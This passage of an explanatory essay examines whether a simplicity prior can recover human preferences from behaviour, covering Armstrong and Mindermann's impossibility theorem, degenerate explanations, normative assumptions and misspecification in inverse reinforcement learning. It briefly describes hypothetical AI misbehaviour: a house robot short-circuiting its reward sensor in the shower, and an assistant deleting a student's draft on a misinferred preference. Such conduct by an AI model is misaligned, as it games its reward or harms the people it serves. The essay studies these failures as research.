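In the experiment's most informative comparison, the researchers weakened the bias by starting one type of network with more widely spread weights, which made complex tables more likely. The simplest tables were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average table, but this network made many more errors on simple targets. This is because the number of tables with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a bias of 2^−K makes each level of complexity about equally likely in total. If the bias were 2^−0.9K, the tables at one level would together be 1,024 times as probable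 as those at a level 100 bits simpler. Weakening the bias also increased errors on two standard sets of images, although those were too large for the full analysis.

This makes the idealised prior relevant to real systems, but they resemble it only loosely. Sterkenburg objects that the experiment identified a bias towards what one kind of compression algorithm can shorten, which is very different from Solomonoff's prior over all programs. Musat also found that drawing weights independently at random for the looped networks in the theorem does not straightforwardly reproduce a prior over short programs.

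Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied how the patterns a network relies on change as it sees more data. They trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and networks relied on it when they had few examples but on shape when they had more. In another, the images carried watermarks that were highly informative but took many examples to learn, and with enough data networks switched from shape to watermarks. Minimum description length predicted the training-set sizes at which the switches would happen, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and actual sizes. However, the researchers estimated a model's length from how quickly a network learned it, so "simple" here partly means "easy for this network to learn".

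The strength of the bias also varies between network designs. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared plain networks with transformers, the design behind large language models, on tasks where the answer depended on whether a hidden set of inputs contained an odd number of ones. Transformers performed better on noisy data but had trouble learning complex patterns, even from many examples. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and were trained differently, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

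A preference for simplicity can lead to good predictions from the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), transformers learned from examples in which some inputs had been flipped at random but the answers still matched the original inputs. On many randomly chosen functions, the transformers predicted almost as well as the data allowed, yet gave wrong answers when the inputs were clean. Peters and colleagues explain that the best way to predict from unreliable inputs is often a simpler function than the one that produced the answers.

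### What a perfect prediction leaves open

An observer using the simplicity prior will soon predict Ana's desserts very well, and Solomonoff's bound limits the errors along the way. But her choices can't reveal a mistake about what she wants, because all three readings of her behaviour (changing taste, weak will and no preference) give each new dessert the same probability, so their relative weights never change. If "no preference" has a description 10 bits shorter than that of "weak will", it starts out 1,024 times as probable and remains so however many desserts the observer sees.

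The simplicity prior is therefore a good way to predict a person's behaviour, but nothing so far shows that it identifies their preferences.

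## Why does the simplest explanation of behaviour fail to show what a person wants?

The shortest explanation of everything Ana does may predict her behaviour perfectly and still be useless for choosing a dessert for her. A theorem shows that at least three such explanations are always close to the shortest in length. The claim that the right explanation is longer than those three is a conjecture, and most of the disagreement is about that.

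### Every reward function fits

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first draft of their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They proved this by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

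Ana's example is small enough that we can count every planner. With two situations and two desserts, there are 4 possible policies. If each reward is either 0 or 1, there are 2^4 = 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4^16 planners, or about 4.3 billion. A planner that turns the reward function "fruit always" into Ana's policy can assign any policy to the other 15 reward functions, so there are 4^15 such planners, or about 1.07 billion. The count is the same for every other reward function, including "cake always" and zero everywhere.

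An observer who starts with all planners equally likely, whatever Ana wants, therefore learns nothing about her preferences. Each of the 16 reward functions had a one-in-four chance (4^15/4^16) of leading to the policy she follows, so they all keep their initial probabilities.

Now suppose another observer assumes that Ana always takes the dessert with the higher reward and breaks ties arbitrarily. Only 65,536 planners behave this way. Her choices now rule out 7 of the 16 reward functions. If all 16 started out equally likely, the probability of "cake when tired, fruit when rested" rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The same choices are informative here only because this observer assumed something about the planner.

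We can learn almost as little about the planner alone from behaviour, since any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward function. Behaviour only limits which planners and reward functions can be paired. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred sensible preferences from a few restaurant visits, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their model contained just six planners, none of which minimised reward. Even then, some of their conclusions were of the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee its own temptation".

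Observing a person in new environments doesn't solve this problem. Moving the café helped Ben's observer because the observer assumed that Ben's planner would work the same way afterwards. Without an assumption like that, a new environment only adds situations to the policy, and every reward function still fits it.

### How badly could an assistant do?

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on the damage in a closely related problem, where an agent reads its rewards from a sensor that may be wrong. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any pattern of sensor errors is possible, every environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the errors change to keep the readings the same. The robot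 therefore cannot tell whether the shower is bad and its reading is wrong, or the shower is good and the reading for baking cakes is wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann's version replaces the faulty sensor with an unknown planner. Suppose an assistant chooses Ana's desserts for ten evenings, and each dessert is worth between 0 and 1 to her. If a menu earns a total of G under some reward function, it earns 10 − G under the mirror image. Take the changing-taste rewards, "cake when tired, fruit when rested", and their mirror image, "fruit when tired, cake when rested". The best menu for each earns 10, so the assistant's menu has a regret of 10 − G under one and G under the other. These add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. No menu can have a regret above 10, which means that every menu's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst possible. In general,

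max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′.

Copying Ana gives a regret of 0 if her tastes change and 10 under the mirror image. Tossing a coin every evening gives an expected regret of at most 5, the best guarantee available, but it ignores everything the assistant has seen her do.

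A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann thought this theorem added little to the earlier one and advised them to emphasise simplicity. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, because a sensor that can err in any way has no connection with the true reward. The same is true of a planner that can be anything. The bound applies to an observer who assumes nothing, and it resembles the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction. A simplicity prior gets around that theorem, so one might hope it would work here too.

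### Explanations that fit trivially

Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy. The first combines zero reward with an *indifferent planner*, which outputs the policy whatever the rewards are. The second combines a *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The third negates both parts of the second, so the reward is −1 for what the person does and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

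The same double negation can be applied to any pair, including the right one. The table shows what an assistant would serve if it accepted each explanation of Ana's desserts, and what she would lose over four tired and six rested evenings if her will is in fact weak.

| Pair | Tired: cake, fruit | Rested: cake, fruit | Planner | Assistant serves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Outputs Ana's policy | Anything | 0 to 10 |
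| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward | What she eats now | 4 |
| Greedy, negated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward | The opposite of what she eats now | 6 |
| Weak will | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward when rested, cake when tired | Fruit every evening | 0 |
| Weak will, negated | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward when rested, cake when tired | Cake every evening | 10 |

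The greedy pair is the same as the changing-taste reading, and the indifferent pair is the same as the no-preference reading. Either could correctly explain one person's choice of desserts, but both are absurd as explanations of a whole life. The greedy pair implies that Ana wanted to miss every train she has missed, and the indifferent pair implies that she wouldn't mind if her house burned down.

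### How close are they to the shortest explanation?

It takes only a few simple steps to turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann list six *basic operations*:

1. Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
2. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always outputs it.
3. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it.
4. Attach zero reward to a planner.
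5. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
6. Negate both parts of a pair.

Operations 1, 2 and 4 produce the indifferent pair. Operations 1, 3 and 5 produce the greedy pair, and adding operation 6 to that sequence negates the greedy pair. A programming language is *c-reasonable* if applying any of these three sequences, or operation 6 alone, adds at most c bits to the shortest description of a pair.

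The theorem about degenerate pairs follows. If the shortest pair compatible with the person's policy has a description L bits long, each of the three sequences turns it into a degenerate pair with a description of at most L + c bits. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the shortest explanation.

Negating both parts of the right pair adds at most c bits to its description. Negating them again gives back the original, so the descriptions of the right pair and the negated pair differ in length by at most c bits.

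An ordinary programming language such as Python gives a rough idea of c. Given a program for the policy, the indifferent planner and the zero reward function take about 30 more characters, or 240 bits. The greedy planner and its reward function take about 75, or 600 bits. A more compact language would need fewer bits. These numbers don't grow with the complexity of the person's policy, even if it takes a billion bits to describe.

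However, 240 bits is a small difference only when compared with a billion. Under the simplicity prior, a gap of c bits changes the odds between two pairs by a factor of 2^c, so a gap of 240 bits changes them by a factor of about 10^72. The prior would overwhelmingly favour the right pair if that pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair were 240 bits longer, but it would overwhelmingly favour the indifferent pair if the right pair were 240 bits longer. The theorem allows both cases, so it doesn't show on its own that Occam's razor fails.

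### Would a lead of ten bits be enough?

Suppose the right pair is ten bits shorter than its negation. The prior then makes it 1,024 times as probable, which looks like plenty.

A ten-bit lead in simplicity hardly matters for prediction, because a rival that gives twice the probability to what Ana eats each evening catches up in ten evenings. But compatible pairs all predict the same desserts, so observing her never changes the lead one has over another, even if that lead favours the wrong pair.

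*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same paper, compares this with a joke theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, and engineers could use either to launch the same satellite. But two explanations of a person that make identical predictions can lead an AI to act very differently. One commenter gives the example of an AI that observes people drinking coffee and avoiding heroin. It might conclude that people drink coffee by mistake and would rather go without it. Or it might conclude that they avoid heroin by mistake and actually want it, since people who try it go on to behave as if they do.

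It is also doubtful that a ten-bit lead means anything. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's view, from 1965, that reasonable languages should agree to within hundreds of bits, as opposed to tens of thousands. He thought this was good enough to define the complexity of *War and Peace*, but two reasonable languages could still easily disagree about which pair is shorter when the difference is only ten bits.

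Changing the language can reverse which is simpler, a planner-reward pair or its negation. Given any language, we can easily define a new one that runs the same programs but negates both parts of any such pair before printing it. A pair that was ten bits shorter than its negation in the old language is ten bits longer than its negation in the new one.

Rejecting the new language as unnatural requires a way to measure how natural a language is. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for one by assuming that unnatural languages are hard for other languages to imitate. A process that moves at random from one language to another that it can imitate should then spend most of its time among the natural ones, and the share of time spent in each language could serve as its weight. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all languages. He also argues that any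 other method would leave at least the ambiguity that comes from renaming the outputs, which includes swapping every pair with its negation.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of language an outstanding problem, and suggests that it may be easier to argue for a natural way of encoding things than for a natural machine. It seems natural to encode a reward as something people usually pursue rather than avoid, which would settle the sign of the reward. But this encoding assumes that people's planners mostly choose actions that increase their reward. That assumption is plausible, but no one could learn it from behaviour alone.

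The number of wrong pairs also matters. If more than 1,024 of them are each ten bits longer than the right pair, together they are more probable than the right one.

### Is the right explanation longer than the trivial ones?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for human behaviour and a reasonable language, the right pair is not among the shortest. They mean a pair that agrees with human judgements about what people want and when they are being irrational. They cannot define this pair precisely, because doing so would already come close to solving the problem.

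The main argument is about information. It uses a function, called B in the first draft, that measures how much immediate reward a person gives up in each situation by not taking the best action. If Ana is weak-willed, B is −1 when she is tired and 0 when she is rested. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere, and for the negated greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. For a real person under the right pair, B would reflect every lapse, bias and failure to plan ahead.

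Anyone who has the right pair can work out both the policy π and the function B with a short program of at most C bits. The right pair must therefore take at least K(π, B) − C bits to describe. The draft assumes that describing B along with the policy takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, so

K(right pair) ≥ K(π, B) − C > K(π) + 4C.

The degenerate pairs take at most K(π) + 4C bits, so under this assumption the right pair is longer than all of them.

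One NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann objected that they had not justified the assumption, that the number 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work, and that C might be large. The reviewer was later convinced by their explanation and raised the paper's score. The published version presents the claim as a conjecture. The size of C is probably not a serious problem. If C is 200 bits, B has to add more than 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text, and a list of human biases would be much longer.

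The more serious difficulty is that B counts only if it adds information to the policy's shortest description. The theorems do not exclude the possibility that the shortest program that produces Ana's behaviour already works by combining her real preferences with her real weaknesses. That program would then contain everything needed to calculate B, so B would add almost nothing. The greedy pair would need a copy of the program to specify which actions to reward, and would be slightly longer than the right pair.

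*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later forum post, argues more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, so an observer needs extra information to deduce them. A commenter objected that behaviour also contains a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to what people want. Armstrong replied that "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want to" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But that explanation is simpler only if the shortest program for the behaviour doesn't already contain the biases, which is the point in dispute. An observer can learn more from a description of someone's biases and preferences than from a description of their behaviour, even if the first takes no more bits, just as a reader can learn more from a short program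 for the digits of π than from a table of the digits.

#### Anchoring

Armstrong and Mindermann's best example is anchoring, the tendency to pay more for something after seeing an unrelated high number. People also pay more for chocolate that tastes better. Both are regularities in what people pay, but most people would call the effect of taste a preference and the effect of the number a bias.

This example mostly withstands the objection. Suppose the shortest program for a shopper's behaviour contains one rule for taste and another for anchoring. The program still need not label either rule as a preference or a bias. If the anchoring rule is part of the planner, the shopper makes mistakes, but if it is part of the reward function, the shopper likes to pay prices close to numbers they have recently seen. The program is about the same length either way, because only the boundary between the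 planner and the reward function has moved.

These labels could take many bits in total, since psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases. If each of 200 rules needed its own one-bit label, the correct set of labels would take 200 bits, while the single rule "everything is a preference" would take almost none. The single rule would then be about 2^200 times as probable under the prior. The labels may take far fewer bits than this, since a rule such as "the effects of irrelevant numbers are mistakes" labels many biases at once. But a program can apply that rule only if it has some way to identify irrelevant numbers.

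#### Cultural variation

People from different cultures often explain the same action differently, some by the person's character and others by the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that separating preference from error depends on many choices that behaviour does not determine, each of which makes the right pair longer to describe.

The evidence is weaker here. Disagreement suggests that observers bring their own assumptions, but it doesn't show how long those assumptions are, since people could disagree about a single yes-or-no question. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgements of one another's irrationality often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation, but these could be long or short.

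#### Past failures

Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors, but have not found one. Work since the paper appeared has made little difference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes researchers still adding psychological detail by hand to improve their models of human behaviour. It also cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

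This is evidence that no short method is easy to find, but the conjecture is only about how long the method must be. "Find the shortest program that produces this person's behaviour, then read off its parts" is a very short method, but nobody has tried it because no computer could carry it out. The history of the subject would therefore be much the same even if this method gave the right answer.

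#### Does the argument prove too much?

Physics also has trivial explanations. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. This explanation fits every observation and is only slightly longer than the shortest program for that history. Few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics, so being close to the shortest explanation cannot be enough reason to prefer a trivial one.

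The comparison is fair to that extent, but the same physical law applies to a great many states, so physicists can see how it acts on new ones. Ana's observer sees what her planner does with only one reward function, her own, and never sees how she would behave if she reasoned in the same way but wanted something else.

The conjecture seems likely, mainly because of the anchoring argument. Even if the right pair is short, many other pairs of about the same length probably separate preference from error differently. A simplicity prior that ruled out the three degenerate pairs would still have to choose among those.

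### Changing the measure of simplicity

If the wrong explanations win because they are too short, measuring simplicity differently may help. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation. He still takes it to suggest that other kinds would fail too.

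#### Charging for running time

The greedy pair looks wasteful. To choose a dessert, its planner computes the reward of each one, and each time the reward function runs Ana's whole policy to check whether she would take that dessert. With two desserts, the policy runs twice. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time, so running the policy twice instead of once adds one bit. With 1,000 options, the repeated runs would add about ten.

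A stricter measure adds the number of steps itself. If the policy takes a million steps, running it 1,000 times adds almost a billion to the total. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this increase by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. If the planner finds that the code just rewards following some policy, it runs that policy once and copies the result. The indifferent pair doesn't need this shortcut, because its planner doesn't use the rewards and takes about as long as the policy alone.

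The proof is only a sketch, and for the two greedy pairs it works only if the planner can read code. As before, it shows only that the degenerate pairs come close to the best score, not that they beat the right pair. A penalty on slow programs may still suit human choices better than program length alone, but nobody has shown whether it would rank the right pair first.

#### Limiting only one part

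An observer might minimise only the length of the reward function, believing that human reasoning is messy but human wants are simple. The shortest reward function is zero everywhere, so the indifferent pair scores best. If the observer minimises only the length of the planner, the two greedy pairs score well, because "take the highest reward" and "take the lowest reward" are among the shortest planners.

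One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a more elaborate score. It rises when the planner and reward function together predict what the person does, and rises further when the reward function alone assigns high values to the person's actions. It also penalises complexity more heavily in the reward function than in the planner. This would reject the negated pairs. For example, the commenter had recently used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, and a negated reward function would imply that he had wanted to stab himself instead.

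If Ana's will is weak, though, the extra credit favours the wrong function for her desserts. "Fruit always" gives 1 for what she does when rested and 0 for what she does when tired, a total of 1. "Cake when tired, fruit when rested" gives a total of 2. The second function therefore scores higher unless the penalty for complexity outweighs the difference, because the score is based on the assumption that people mostly want what they do.

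Armstrong replied that ruling out any one reward function is easy and takes at most one bit, but that very many would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter answered that a good test excludes large numbers of reward functions at once. If each test halved the candidates, 20 tests would leave about one in a million. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints would rule out many reward functions, but doubted that the result would be safe and wanted to see the constraints written out.

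Another commenter proposed looking for a simple reward function that the person pursues effectively, but noticed that this tends to pick out things that are useful for almost any purpose. Most people try to earn money, for example, whatever they want it for, so "wants money" would score well for nearly everyone. Effectiveness is also hard to define. If human actions were making the future worse than random actions would, an AI using this test might conclude that people wanted a worse future.

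#### Asking for a balance

Each of the three degenerate pairs puts nearly all of its complexity into either the planner or the reward function, so a rule requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer by mixing the indifferent pair with the greedy pair. They divide the situations into two groups by some simple test and use one pair in each group. If the test is whether Ana is tired, then under the mixture she doesn't care what she eats when tired and wants fruit when rested. With more situations, moving the dividing line can give any balance of complexity between the two parts of the mixed pair. The mixture may not be the shortest balanced pair, but they see no reason to expect the right pair to be shorter than the mixture.

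They also complain that most proposals like this come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from any understanding of planners and rewards. That seems fair in this case, since there is no obvious reason why a description of how someone reasons should be as long as a description of what they want.

#### Choosing another language

In some languages the right pair is the shortest, as the first draft states. A language could have single words for craving, willpower, forgetfulness and regret, each standing for a detailed model of how people experience it. "Wants fruit, but gives in to cravings when tired" would then be a very short program.

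This may be why the weak-will reading seems so simple to people who hear about Ana. They already have such a language, and can describe her in one sentence because the listener already understands the terms. A computer needs the same definitions, and whoever writes them must decide which feelings count as cravings and which as preferences. They cannot decide this from a record of Ana's desserts, however long it is.

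## What has to be added to behaviour before preferences can be recovered?

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If Ana yawned, took the cake and sighed, most of her friends would say she had given in to temptation. Yet every reward function fits her behaviour under some planner, whether her friends or a computer are interpreting it.

Her friends can judge her because they share *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake. For example, they assume that a sigh expresses regret. Without that assumption, sighing is just another thing she does on tired evenings that needs explaining, like eating the cake.

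*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives other examples of assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, although language models trained on what people write about each other may supply many of the entries.

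Shared assumptions explain why people agree, but they don't show that people are right. If all of Ana's friends wrongly believed that nobody really likes cake, they would still agree with each other. An engineer therefore has to choose which assumptions to give a system, and there are several candidates.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Suppose Ana is never indifferent between cake and fruit, and her preference can depend only on whether she is tired or rested. Four reward functions are then possible. She eats cake on four tired evenings and fruit on six rested ones. If she wants cake when tired and fruit when rested, she gets what she wants all ten times. She gets it six times if she always wants fruit, four times if she always wants cake, and never if she wants fruit when tired and cake when rested.

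An observer who assumes that people get what they want more often than not can rule out the last two. This is progress, because a preference for simplicity could not distinguish a reward function from its negative. But both plausible readings, changing taste and weak will, remain possible.

A more refined version treats people's errors as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory explain many biases, but they consider it extremely difficult in practice. This approach also assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

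### Listing the biases in advance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave their model a short list of possible biases and used the data to select among them. One was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. A common formula divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k measures impatience. With k = 0.2, $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 now and $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available at once and the $110 a day later is worth only 91.7, so the person takes the $100.

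If such a person sees the change coming, they might take a longer way home to avoid passing a bakery. The detour makes little sense for someone who simply likes cake, so an observer whose list of possible biases includes weak will can treat the detour as evidence of it.

A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe an agent near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one it prefers.

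All of this depends on the list of biases including the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer that considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A helpful assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

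### Watching people when their goal is known

If an observer already knows what someone wants in one task, their behaviour there reveals how they plan. The observer can then use that knowledge to infer what they want in other tasks. Suppose Ana, playing cards for money, is patient when rested but takes small, certain wins when tired. This suggests that tiredness makes her impatient, which supports the weak-will explanation of the cake.

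The observer has assumed that Ana wants only money from the game and that she plans the same way when playing cards as when choosing dessert. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### Asking people about their mistakes

Asking Ana whether the cake was a mistake seems easier. It gives the observer a direct answer for each choice they ask about, but it assumes that she judges her own choices correctly.

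Armstrong and Mindermann object that such answers are unstable. They cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies found that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

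Ana might call the cake a mistake at breakfast and defend it in the evening. The observer then has to decide which of these judgements counts, which is the original problem again. Her answers are still useful, though, because if she calls the cake a mistake at every time of day and however the question is put, the observer would need a rather strange assumption to ignore her.

### Looking at how the choice was made

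Two people can make the same choice for opposite reasons, and the difference may be visible in how they reached it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, a 1 in 990 chance if all the cards she can't see are equally likely. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding.

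A poker player who calls may want money and be almost certain from the cards that she will win. Or she may want her opponent, Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, because his confidence suggests that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is the best move under both, given what she believes in each case.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to tell whether she wants money or Bob. If she wants money, the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob, the code estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half, because she is trying to lose.

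This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold the chance of losing, and a brain has no variable names at all. Inspection provides information that the policy leaves out, so it could settle cases that behaviour cannot, but the observer must still assume which parts of the process represent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, we could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but they add that interpreting her play would already require a great many normative assumptions.

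### Can a system learn the biases from data?

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the planner instead of having an engineer choose one. They simulated six kinds of agent moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards. One kind was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of these allowed for its own future temptation. A fourth was short-sighted. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each kind also had a version that made random errors.

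The system received 8,000 policies and used a neural network as the planner. Both main methods assumed that an agent plans the same way in every maze. In one method, calibration, the system was given the rewards in 7,000 mazes and had to infer them in the other 1,000. The other method assumed near-rationality. The network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and the system then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

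The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that someone could collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. The table averages this score over each group of agents.

| Method | Six agents without random errors | Six agents with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
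| Learn both, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume the agent is optimal, with exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But for the agents without random errors, five of which had a systematic bias, it did no better than assuming optimality. Learning helped most when agents had both a systematic bias and random errors. For the hyperbolic discounters with random errors, calibration scored 99%, compared with 76% for assuming noisy rationality.

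The neural network also hurt performance, because it could only approximate good planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation for an optimal agent, the score for agents without random errors rose to 96%. Exact planning with a slightly wrong assumption therefore beat a flexible planner learned from thousands of examples. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals which square that is, however odd its route. Ana's case is harder, because a weak will changes which dessert she ends up with.

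The method that scored 3% did not start by assuming that the agent was nearly rational. In new mazes with the same rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, more than any other method in the table. The version that started with that assumption predicted 64%. The method that best predicted behaviour was therefore almost useless for identifying what the agent wanted, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

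The experiment involved no people, and few human tasks come with thousands of examples in which the goal is known.

### What does a wrong assumption cost?

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies a learner that assumes a planner f when the person's real planner is g. The learner sees the policy g(R), where R is the person's true reward function, and looks for a reward function R̂ for which f(R̂) is the same policy. The error is harmless if R̂ always has the same best policies as R or, by a stricter standard, if it always ranks all policies in the same order as R.

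A learner that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate no error by either standard. Assuming noisy rationality is safer. By the looser standard, this assumption is harmless as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. By the stricter standard, the learner can be wrong only about β, the person's reliability. A weak-willed Ana meets neither condition, because what she does most often when tired is not what is best for her.

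None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a mistake about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had supposed two years earlier. They measured the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. An error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function as far as about 0.5 from the true one.

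In Ben's example, suppose he loves the café, which gives him 501, but hates the walk home from it, which gives him −1,000. With his discount factor of 0.5, a café visit is worth 501 − 500 = 1 to him and a park visit is still worth 3, so he behaves as before. An observer who knows the reward for the walk, but thinks his discount factor is 0.51, will conclude that the café gives him 511, because 511 − 510 = 1. If an assistant then plans for Ben using the inferred reward and his true discount factor, it will value a café visit at 511 − 500 = 11 and send him there every time. A smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same mistake if the two rewards were larger.

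Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This is less worrying because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the proof concerns reward functions very close to zero. If the café gave Ben 0.001 more reward than the park, he would go there 50.025% of the time. An observer could easily get the order wrong, but the mistake would hardly matter to Ben.

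#### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in the assumed planner can be disastrous but usually aren't. To show how they can be, they constructed a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, except that under one particular reward function the person is vastly more likely to take the actions that appear in the learner's data. These actions cover such a narrow range that the real and assumed planners are almost identical overall, yet the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues think this case is too contrived to be likely in practice.

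Their main result is a limit on the error:

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) D.

Here θ is the list of numbers describing the true reward function, θ̂ is the learner's estimate, and D measures how far the assumed policy differs from the real one in the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when a change in reward has a clearer effect on behaviour. Because the bound applies to the squared error, making D a hundred times smaller makes the guaranteed limit on the error only ten times smaller.

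The limit requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds mild.

The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. As the researchers made the assumed planner more like the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error caused a large error in the reward.

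This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues do little to examine the log-concavity condition and assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also criticise the measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. In Ben's example, the error in the café's reward shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it is 1,000 times as large, and a difference of only 2 determines where he should go. Improving the model of a person will usually improve the inferred reward, as Hong and colleagues say, but that alone doesn't show whether the model is good enough to act on.

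### Stating how wrong people might be

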